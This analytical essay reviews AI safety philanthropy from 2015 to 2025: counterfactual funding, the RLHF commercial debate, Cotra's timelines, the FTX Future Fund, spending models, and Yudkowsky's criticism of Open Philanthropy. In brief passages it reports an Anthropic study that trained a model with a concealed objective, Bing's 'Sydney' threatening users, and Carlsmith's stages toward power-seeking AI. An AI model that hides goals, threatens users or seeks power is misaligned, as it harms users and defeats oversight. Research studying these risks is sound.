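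The field was tiny by any of these counts when OpenAI released GPT-3. McAleese's list of 70 technical groups also suggests that few started in the years when the critics say funders were too cautious. It includes three founded in 2017–2019 and nine founded in 2021 alone. Groups that closed early are more likely to be missing from the list, which would make the count for 2017–2019 too low.

### What another $100 million would have bought

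The table shows one way donors could have divided an extra $100 million for technical safety research from 2016 to 2019. That sum is more than five times the roughly $19 million that Open Philanthropy is known to have committed to AI risk in those years, excluding grants to OpenAI and CSET. The cost per researcher is Farquhar's figure for company laboratories, $300,000 a year. The computing cost is $700 a month for a cloud machine with one GPU, a 2017 figure from Christiano and colleagues. The costs for students and labelling are assumptions.

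| Purpose | Amount | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | $60 million | $300,000 a year | 200 researcher-years |
| Doctoral students | $15 million | $100,000 a year | 150 student-years, or 30 five-year doctorates |
| Computing | $20 million | $8,400 per machine-year | About 2,400 machine-years |
| Human labelling | $5 million | $15 an hour | About 330,000 hours |

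If hiring had grown steadily, 200 researcher-years would have meant 20 extra people in 2016 and 80 in 2019. The existing field probably supplied about 120 researcher-years over the same period, assuming it had a dozen people in 2016 and 30 in 2017, then grew steadily to 50 in 2020. So the money could have more than doubled the research workforce, not counting the students.

The extra money would not have doubled the amount of good research. A dozen experienced people could not have supervised 20 newcomers in 2016 without giving up much of their own work, and Open Philanthropy had already been disappointed by many of the proposals in the 2015 grant round. But if only a third of the new researcher-years had been as productive as the existing ones, that would still have added 67, more than half of what the field had. A funder would have had to be very pessimistic about new researchers to expect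 the extra money to achieve almost nothing. It is harder to say whether it would have achieved more than the same money spent in 2023.

Computing was a smaller obstacle for the experiments of the time. Atari experiments like those of 2017 cost about $25 a run, so $20 million would have paid for 800,000 of them, far more than anyone could have used. The 320 GPU-days for the 2020 summariser would have cost about $7,500 at the 2017 price. OpenAI probably used faster and more expensive chips, but even at ten times that price, the computing would have cost a quarter as much as employing one researcher for a year.

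Training a large language model from scratch was much more expensive. If a data-centre chip in 2020 could sustain 30 trillion calculations a second and rented for $1.50 an hour, the computing for GPT-3 would have cost about $4.4 million. Failed runs, engineers and data would have added a lot to that. A philanthropic laboratory with $100 million could still have tried to build a model of that size for safety research, but it would have had to commit to large language models before GPT-3 showed how capable they could be. If it had succeeded before OpenAI, it would also have advanced the technology its donors feared.

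### Work that could have started sooner, and work that could not

Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, is the strongest example of technical work that more money could have sped up. Chris Olah, one of Open Philanthropy's early advisers, and his colleagues began publishing their "Circuits" research in March 2020. They studied image-recognition networks, which had been widely available for years, so a team several times larger could have started in 2017 without waiting for GPT-3. A bigger team might have made less progress per person, since the subject had few established methods, but it would have trained people who could move on to language models later.

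Human feedback is a weaker example. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues released code, some of their labels and trained versions of a small GPT-2 model. Outside groups could then have studied the method's failures at low cost, such as why labellers rewarded copying or how soon a reward model breaks down when a policy is optimised against it. Before 2019 they would have had to build the tools themselves, as OpenAI did.

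Training programmes for alignment researchers did not depend on advances in AI. MIRI's retraining programme shows that people had the idea by 2018, and an engineer who spent that year learning alignment research could have been working on GPT-3 in 2020. The limit on such programmes was the number of people who could teach. A programme as large as today's MATS would have had too few mentors, but one several times the size of MIRI's might have found enough.

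Other work had to wait for larger models. Christiano wanted to go beyond RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer to help a person judge it. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he wrote that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He was wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning that they needed models roughly 100 times larger. He thought the best argument against the impact of his early work was that most follow-ups to RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, so researchers could have worked on something else until better models arrived. A donor who had put tens of millions into debate in 2018 would have paid for many disappointing experiments, though the researchers might have learned sooner that debate needed larger models.

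The research agenda that many funders and researchers followed in these years has also aged unevenly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three co-authors described five problems, illustrated mainly with a cleaning robot:

- It might break things on its way to a goal.
- It might exploit flaws in its reward.
- People might be unable to check its work often enough.
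- It might try something dangerous in order to learn.
- It might fail in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

Models in the summarisation experiments exploited flaws in their reward, and checking a system's work is still a central problem. Dangerous exploration mattered much less for GPT-3 than for a robot, because GPT-3 learned mostly by predicting existing text. Research on how to stop an agent in a small simulated room from knocking over a vase also did little to help people make GPT-3 truthful, though it may become more useful as language models take more actions on their own. Part of a larger budget in 2017 would have gone to these weaker areas, because no one knew then which areas were weaker.

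### Whether safety research sped up products

More money for RLHF could also have done harm. RLHF makes a language model more useful to customers, so an earlier success could have brought forward both a safety method and the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. The most detailed argument about the size of this effect is in the discussion under Christiano's post, where his main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum.

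Christiano argued in January 2023 that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and had a better underlying model than its predecessors. He also thought someone else would soon have applied RLHF to language models. Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He attributed about $10 billion of additional investment in AI to ChatGPT, and most of that to RLHF.

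The InstructGPT experiment provides some evidence on their disagreement. In 73% of comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of an equally large model trained only on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning therefore helped, but Ouyang and colleagues also found that training on demonstrations alone clearly improved on GPT-3. These ratings compare single responses, so we can't tell from them how many people would have signed up for a chatbot.

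Commenters on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* also compared OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and highly rated outputs, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the difference in quality between the two was real but modest. One commenter who had tried an earlier model and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

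Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He saw it as an example of what companies would have had without RLHF and called it "economically unviable". But this view depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January.

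Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they defined their terms. Habryka was referring to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano was probably willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2–5%. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both guesses are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to RLHF is smaller. Christiano estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 at a few days. The two held opposing views and Christiano had a personal stake, but even the highest of their guesses is under four months.

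Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. A critic who thinks more funding in 2017 would have produced better-behaved language models by 2020 should expect it to have produced more attractive products by then too. Christiano didn't think this would have been so bad, partly because hiding what AI could do might only have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. Habryka worried more about drawing companies like Microsoft and Google into a race, which could also make regulation harder.

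This objection has less force against other kinds of safety work. Neither research into how an image network recognises a curve nor MIRI's mathematics gave anyone a product to sell. The objection is a reason for a donor in 2017 to have preferred interpretability or training to more RLHF, but it doesn't justify a small total budget. In the same discussion, Christiano said he was more worried about the possible harm from safety-motivated people having helped to train large language models in the first place than about RLHF.

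### Which early lines of research lasted

RLHF spread far beyond the safety field. The number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to a keyword count published in 2026. Most of the later authors were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. This spread shows that the early work was influential, but it also suggests that companies would eventually have paid for the method themselves. The case for charitable funding was strongest before RLHF had obvious commercial value, and even then two companies did the work.

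Interpretability also grew, from 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025 by the same count, and there is now some evidence that it can find a hidden problem. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out patterns in a network's internal activity. The third was not allowed to use them and found the objective by searching the training data. The tools were therefore helpful but not essential in this test, and the researchers had planted the problem themselves.

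Few researchers now pursue the theoretical work that received much of the early money. In McAleese's 2025 list, groups working on "agent foundations", which includes the kind of theory MIRI pursued, account for 8 of about 620 active technical staff. Interpretability accounts for about 120, although that figure includes everyone McAleese counted at Anthropic. MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy in 2024. These numbers measure what researchers now choose to work on and what funders choose to support, and theory might still prove necessary for systems far more capable than today's. So far, though, the numbers fit the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 better than the hopes behind its later grants to MIRI.

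The university grants are harder to judge from the research alone. In 2016, Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley published a framework in which a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as a special case of this framework, but they didn't need the framework to build it. The more lasting benefit of such grants may be the people trained with the money.

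## 2020–2022: Forecasts, unspent money and models of when to spend

A donor choosing in 2017 between training researchers and saving the money needed some estimate of how many years were left before transformative AI. Open Philanthropy's most detailed estimate did not appear until September 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, posted *Draft report on AI timelines* after working on it from about May 2019 to July 2020. Cotra (2020) warned that the report's conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view".

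### Cotra's forecast

Cotra asked when a developer might first be able to afford the computing to train a transformative model with methods like those of 2020. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computing that would take. People call the method "biological anchors" because each version of the comparison bases the estimate on a different biological quantity. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* gives her central estimate for each anchor, in arithmetic operations, and the weight she put on it.

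| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
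| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all animals have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to every anchor being too low. The anchor with the most weight requires about 100 billion times as many operations as training GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³.

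She then projected three trends:

- Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- From 2025, the most a developer will spend on one training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

While all three last, they multiply what a developer can afford by about 2.5 each year, or tenfold every 2.6 years. At that pace, getting from the lowest anchor to the highest takes about 33 years. Combining everything, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050.

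This was consistent with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarised Cotra's result as more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, and said that his own best guesses were similar. He suspected that her method was more likely to give dates too late than too early, but preferred to be cautious.

Cotra said in the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the date when training becomes affordable is only a proxy for when transformative AI arrives, which could be sooner or later. Karnofsky defended the method on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

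Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She now put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that AI might not have to automate all of science to be transformative. If it could do most of the work of AI research, it would speed up the automation of the rest. Such a system also might not need to learn new skills as quickly as people do, and that requirement had been her main reason for expecting long and expensive training. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the pace of her three trends, correcting that error alone moves the date about two and a half years earlier.

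Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that she had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but that algorithms had improved about threefold a year, not about 1.3-fold as she had assumed. With threefold progress, the effective computing power a developer can afford grows tenfold in 1.3 years instead of 2.6. With the measured figures, Tom Davidson's updated version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

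Most of the data behind the correction to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress comes from 2020–2025. Critics can point out that she had written that she spent the least time on this topic, and that her original estimate relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. Her original date for transformative AI was not unusual, however. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the median was 2039 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2059 in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, while a statistical model called "semi-informative priors" gave only an 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050.

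### Forty-six billion dollars

A funding overhang is money that donors have set aside for a cause but cannot or will not yet give. In July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* how much money people in effective altruism had committed to all their causes.

| Donors | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 |
| Founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | 16.5 |
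| GiveWell's other donors (present value of future gifts) | 3.3 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 |
| Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can and medium-sized donors | 1.8 |
| Total | 46.1 |

Todd estimated yearly giving at $420 million and called it just over 1% of the total, though his figures give 0.9%. The median answer at a 2020 meeting of leaders in effective altruism was that donors should give 3% of their capital each year. Todd saw this gap as an argument for giving more now, but a fairly weak one, because the quality of the available grants also mattered.

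The ratio understates how quickly donors were giving before 2020. The $420 million was an estimate from early 2020, based partly on Open Philanthropy's average giving in 2017–2019, while the $46 billion included the later rise in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Todd's figures for 2015 are about $160 million in giving from $10 billion of capital, or 1.6%. In early 2020 he thought longtermist donors were giving about 3%. All his figures were rough. He first thought the total could be off by $10 billion, but in a talk that October, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said it could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

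Todd used made-up round numbers to show why the money had piled up. He assumed that in 2015 there were 2,500 committed people, and that donors wanted to employ 30% of them at $100,000 a year each, for a total of $75 million. If $10 billion can yield $200 million a year indefinitely, that leaves $125 million a year unspent. With 7,500 people and $50 billion in 2021, the unspent income grows to $775 million. On these figures, there was already an overhang in 2015, when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant.

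This assumes donors want to hire only people who are already committed. Todd noted they could also pay outsiders such as academics, as Open Philanthropy did with its university grants. He thought the scarcest people were those who could evaluate grants, run large projects and think of good ways to spend large sums.

### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's founders tried to spend much faster. Their Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, opened in February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff said they planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought they could give as much as $1 billion.

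By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI. It had given more than 100 "regrantors" a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to make grants with. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the AI grants, worth about $11 million. A three-week open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69 of them, including 15 on AI worth about $5 million.

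In under four months, the fund gave AI projects about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy is known to have committed to AI risk in 2015–2020, excluding grants to OpenAI and CSET. This is good evidence that a funder short of grantmakers can rely on other people's judgement. It is weaker evidence about what was possible in 2016, because the field was many times larger by 2022. We also can't judge how good the grants were from how quickly they were made. The staff had planned to assess the regranting programme more systematically after a six-month trial, which ran until about October.

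The fund's staff and regrantors had committed over $210 million by September, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). In November FTX collapsed and the whole team resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that they expected to be unable to honour many of their promised grants, and that they said they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them.

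Todd had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. Moskovitz's fortune, the other large one, was also volatile. Forbes put it at $8 billion in 2015, $25 billion in mid-2021 and $8.2 billion in October 2022. The decision to save rather than donate in 2015 therefore looked wise in 2021 but much less so a year later.

### A simple rule for spending a fund

Whether 1% a year is too little depends on how long the money has to last. The simplest model that gives an answer has one donor with a fund of *F* dollars, who spends *x*(*t*) on AI safety in year *t* and invests the rest at a yearly return of *r*. Three assumptions drive the result:

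- The benefit from a year's spending is log *x*. Going from $5 million to $10 million helps as much as going from $50 million to $100 million.
- In every year there is the same chance *h* that transformative AI arrives. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*).
- Only work done before it arrives counts, and there is no other reason to prefer benefits sooner.

The donor wants the largest expected total benefit,

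∫ e^(−*ht*) log *x*(*t*) d*t*,

taken over all future years. Since a dollar saved today grows to e^(*rt*) dollars by year *t*, the spending plan has to satisfy

∫ e^(−*rt*) *x*(*t*) d*t* = *F*.

Under the best plan, the donor can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar saved until year *t* becomes e^(*rt*) dollars. Each of them adds 1/*x*(*t*) to the benefit, because that is the slope of the logarithm, and the work is in time with probability e^(−*ht*). The product of the three, e^((*r*−*h*)*t*)/*x*(*t*), must therefore be the same in every year, which means that

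*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) e^((*r*−*h*)*t*).

Putting this into the budget gives *x*(0)/*h* = *F*, so *x*(0) = *hF*. The fund then grows at the rate *r* − *h*, as spending does, so **the donor spends the fraction *h* of what is left every year**. This fraction does not depend on the investment return. A higher return makes waiting more attractive, but it also makes the donor richer and able to spend more now, and with logarithmic benefits the two effects cancel exactly.

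If a forecast gives a 10% chance within twenty years, then e^(−20*h*) = 0.9 and *h* is 0.53%. If the forecast is a median of *m* years, *h* is 0.693/*m*. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical $10 billion, about the size of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune in the period. The last column assumes that the donors reserve 12% of the fund for AI and spend the rest on other causes. The 12% is between AI's 10% share of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2019, with the big grants spread over their terms, and the 15% that Cook and Corlouer assumed in their model.

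| Forecast | *h* | Yearly spending, whole fund for AI | Yearly spending, 12% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance in 20 years | 0.53% | $53 million | $6 million |
| Median of 30 years | 2.3% | $231 million | $28 million |
| Median of 10 years | 6.9% | $693 million | $83 million |

The first row uses Karnofsky's minimum from 2016, the second Cotra's forecast of 2020, and the third roughly what her method would have given with accurate figures for algorithmic progress. Open Philanthropy's AI commitments in 2015–2020 averaged between $19 million and $27 million a year. If the whole fortune was for AI, this was at most half the right amount on any of these forecasts. If AI's share was 12%, this spending was three or four times the right amount on the first forecast, about right or somewhat low on the second, and less than a third of the right amount on the third.

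The right share for AI depends on how much good the money could do elsewhere, so the rule can't determine it. But a 12% share looks low compared with Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan to devote at least half of its capital to the long-term future. If half of that had been for AI, the rule with a 30-year median would give $58 million a year, two to three times what Open Philanthropy committed.

Karnofsky's 10% is also a poor guide to *h*. He gave it only as a minimum, and a constant yearly chance of 0.53% means an average wait of 190 years. If the yearly chance can change over time, the same derivation gives a more general rule, that yearly spending should equal the fund divided by the average number of years left. A 10% chance in the first twenty years is also compatible with an average wait of 80 years, which gives $125 million a year instead of $53 million. So even a doner who fully accepted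 Karnofsky's estimate would have needed to know what he expected after 2036.

The model doesn't account for early work making later work more productive, as training researchers does. Including this would favour spending sooner. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that work aimed at AI arriving early also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI arrives later. On the other hand, the model ignores that old research may become irrelevant, that donors may learn which projects work, and that a funder may have too few staff to spend the money well. It also leaves out other donors and any effect of the spending on AI progress.

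### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer's model of a single funder adds several of these features. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well, and spends *x* a year on research and *y* on influence over AI developers. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred inputs, money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change as follows:

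d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) *y*^0.2 *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

In the model, research spending is raised to the power 0.3 and influence spending to the power 0.2, so doubling a year's budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research or 1.15 times as much new influence. About 3% of research becomes useless each year, while influence has a half-life of 2.8 years. Existing influence makes it easier to gain more, but competition, *c*(*t*), raises its price. A dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015.

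Research and influence combine into a "preparedness" score *S*, in which either can partly replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of the score,

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))),

where *l* sets how steep the curve is and *S*₀ is the score at which the chance is 50%. More preparedness does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder maximises

∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*,

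where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives in year *t*. The 2% discount allows for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work pointless. A computer program searches for the best spending plan, though it doesn't always find it.

Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI, assuming that about 15% of effective altruism's money was for AI risk. They expected the $4 billion to grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Cook chose the inputs and wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The table gives the average share of this money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

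| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. For Open Philanthropy, they divided $80 million of AI spending in 2021 by a sixth of its $17.8 billion and got 2.6%. For the Future Fund, they divided $31 million by a tenth of FTX's $16.6 billion and got 1.9%. These rates depend on the assumed share for AI as heavily as the simple rule does. If Open Philanthropy had meant only 5% of its money for AI, it was already spending 9% of that a year.

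The timing of spending matters a lot in some of these cases and hardly at all in others. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan improves the funder's objective by 39% in the medium-difficulty case with a median AGI date of 2030. The gain is 15% with a 2040 median, and under 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

Cook and Corlouer also changed the inputs one at a time. The best spending rate rises if the discount is higher or if large budgets lose less effectiveness. It falls if the fund grows more slowly, but stays above what funders were spending. A funder with a tenth of the money should spend a smaller fraction of it and save until it can reach the steep part of the S-curve, while one with ten times the money should spend a much larger fraction. In November 2022 Cook varied nearly all the inputs together, using a small number of random samples. The best constant rate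 was then 4–6% a year, far below the highest figures in the table.

### Objections, and what the model implies for 2015–2020

One reader who examined the model in detail thought it was on the right track if a single actor controlled the whole AI safety budget. With several donors, each has to consider how the others will respond, so the problem becomes one of game theory and has different answers. He also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. For example, the calculated value of saving money for an effort just before AGI depended on whether one counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such effort, and that one large actor was a reasonable approximation because safety funders shared a goal. He accepted that other errors might remain and hoped to publish a corrected version.

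Other readers doubted that faster spending would help at all. One suggested that funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, whereas in the model there is always another, slightly worse project to fund. He also worried that lavish spending would damage the movement's reputation. Cook and Corlouer had conceded part of this, writing that funders seemed short of people to vet grants and of projects that could grow, and that the model couldn't represent these limits easing over time.

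Within weeks, FTX's collapse undercut the starting sum in Cook and Corlouer's model. They had derived it from a total of $32.3 billion, more than half of which was Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. In the model, halving the money lowers the value of the funder's objective by 31% and also lowers the best rate of spending.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model that gives lower spending rates. Under this model, donors should save everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spend about 3% a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades. Even on an aggressive timeline, the best rate stays below about 5%. Its author said that the model was not correct, though it might still be right in the ways that matter.

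Cook and Corlouer's 2050 median was 28 years away when they wrote, about as far off as Cotra's median was in 2020. Their spending rates for that case are 5–15% a year. Todd estimated $10 billion for 2015, and 15% of that is $1.5 billion. Cook and Corlouer's rates would mean spending $75 million to $225 million of it a year, and the rival model's 3% would mean $45 million. Open Philanthropy's average of $19 million to $27 million a year was 1.3–1.8% of the $1.5 billion, so on these assumptions it spent too little by either model.

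This partly supports the critics, but the inputs describe conditions in 2022. The sum available for AI in 2015 was less than half of Cook and Corlouer's $4 billion, and in their model a smaller fund should spend more slowly. In 2015–2020 there were also far fewer researchers to pay, and Cotra had not yet published her forecast. A funder who believed only that there was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and otherwise expected a very long wait, could have used the simple rule to justify spending less than Open Philanthropy did.

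In the model, Cook's guesses about decay also favour early research over early influence, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was mainly for influence. If research loses 3% of its value a year, 86% of the research a donor bought in 2017 was still useful in 2022. For influence the figure is only 29%. Influence was cheaper in 2017, but a dollar spent on it then left less than half as much influence in 2022 as a dollar spent that year could buy, unless the early influence had helped the donor gain more.

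## 2021–2025: The critics' version and the replies of those who were there

Yudkowsky disputed the forecast that models of when to spend take as given. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the amount of computing a brain does is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, because the two work so differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would expect human-level AI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought progress depended on how much researchers know about building AI, and that nobody in 2020 could say what they would know in 2040. He was also suspicious that Cotra's median fell thirty years after her report, because according to an old half-joking rule, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

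Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. He used the method to set rough limits on when AI would arrive, and wrote that people who expected it soon for other reasons had no reason to change their minds after reading Cotra. A month earlier, he had said that he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him. Yudkowsky thought the caveats made things worse, because care gives a long report authority even when its method should be thrown out.

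They were partly arguing about different uses of Cotra's method. It can be a fair reply to someone who expects nothing before 2100 and still be a poor guide for a donor choosing between planning for 2035 and planning for 2050.

### The charge of December 2025

Four years later Yudkowsky set out a broader complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He had often criticised Open Philanthropy in private and wanted insiders to correct him before he wrote up his account. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford had overly long AI timelines and underestimated the chance of ruin. He thought these beliefs controlled the funding and that the organisation promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His two examples were Cotra's forecast and a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, who put the risk of catastrophe at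 about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that the two reports were representative and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money.

Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with a median AI timeline under thirty years or an estimated probability of ruin above 10% had real power over substantial grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count internal debate, invitations to speak, forum posts by mid-level staff, or Karnofsky's public statement that there was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Yudkowsky compared that statement to one made on a ship that has struck an iceberg. As someone shouts for the passengers to get to the lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

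Yudkowsky explained the cutoff in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*. He said that ChatGPT changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, so a bold statement made after its release doesn't show what anyone would have dared to act on before.

That is a sensible test of courage, but it is hard to apply to the years in dispute. Cotra finished her draft in mid-2020 and Carlsmith published his in 2021, so neither report could have shaped the grants of 2015–2019. Even MIRI's largest grant from Open Philanthropy came before both. The reports are relevant to the charge only if they recorded what the funder already believed.

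### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considered whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the path to that outcome into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans and understands its own strategic position | 65% |
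| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

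Yudkowsky objected that this commits what he calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate-sounding probability and multiplies them into a small number. The arithmetic is correct, but people are reluctant to write down figures like 95%. They also tend to forget that once the first few steps have happened, the next is much more likely, and they leave out other routes to the same result. These habits greatly affect the final estimate. Six steps give 5% at 60% each, 26% at 80% and 53% at 90%.

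Carlsmith explicitly made his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, which answers part of the objection but doesn't show that he adjusted them enough. Timelines explain little of the gap between him and MIRI. Soares, who reviewed the report, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, but using that figure for the first step raises Carlsmith's total only to 6.7%. Doubling both 40% figures instead raises it to about 21%. He and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people could regain control after things went wrong.

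A low estimate of the chance of ruin is also a weak explanation for a small budget. To a longtermist funder, a 5% chance of losing the whole future is enormous. Raising the estimate to 20% might justify giving AI a larger share, but 5% already justified spending far more than 0.2% of a fortune each year if good projects were available.

### What insiders conceded

The fullest concession on LessWrong came from a former member of CHAI, apparently Rohin Shah, judging by a 2019 interview the comment cited. Shah wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, they would be a median of about thirty years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. He had some knowledge of this beyond the public record. But he thought the summary left out a lot of detail, and he didn't recall Open Philanthropy trying to promote those numbers. He said it published its reports to help everyone reason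 about the subject.

Shah's own views were close to the ones he was describing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without further effort by longtermists. In 2025 he still considered 10% a reasonable estimate of that risk, so when he conceded the point about Open Philanthropy, he was not saying it had made a mistake.

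Karnofsky conceded more about timelines. He said that in November 2021, and broadly for several years before, he had seen a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100. He had given at least a 10% chance by 2036, but could have sympathised with someone who said 40–50%. By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier numbers might count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change had been. This is one of the few insider admissions that cover the years before 2020, and it supplies the link that Yudkowsky's two reports could not.

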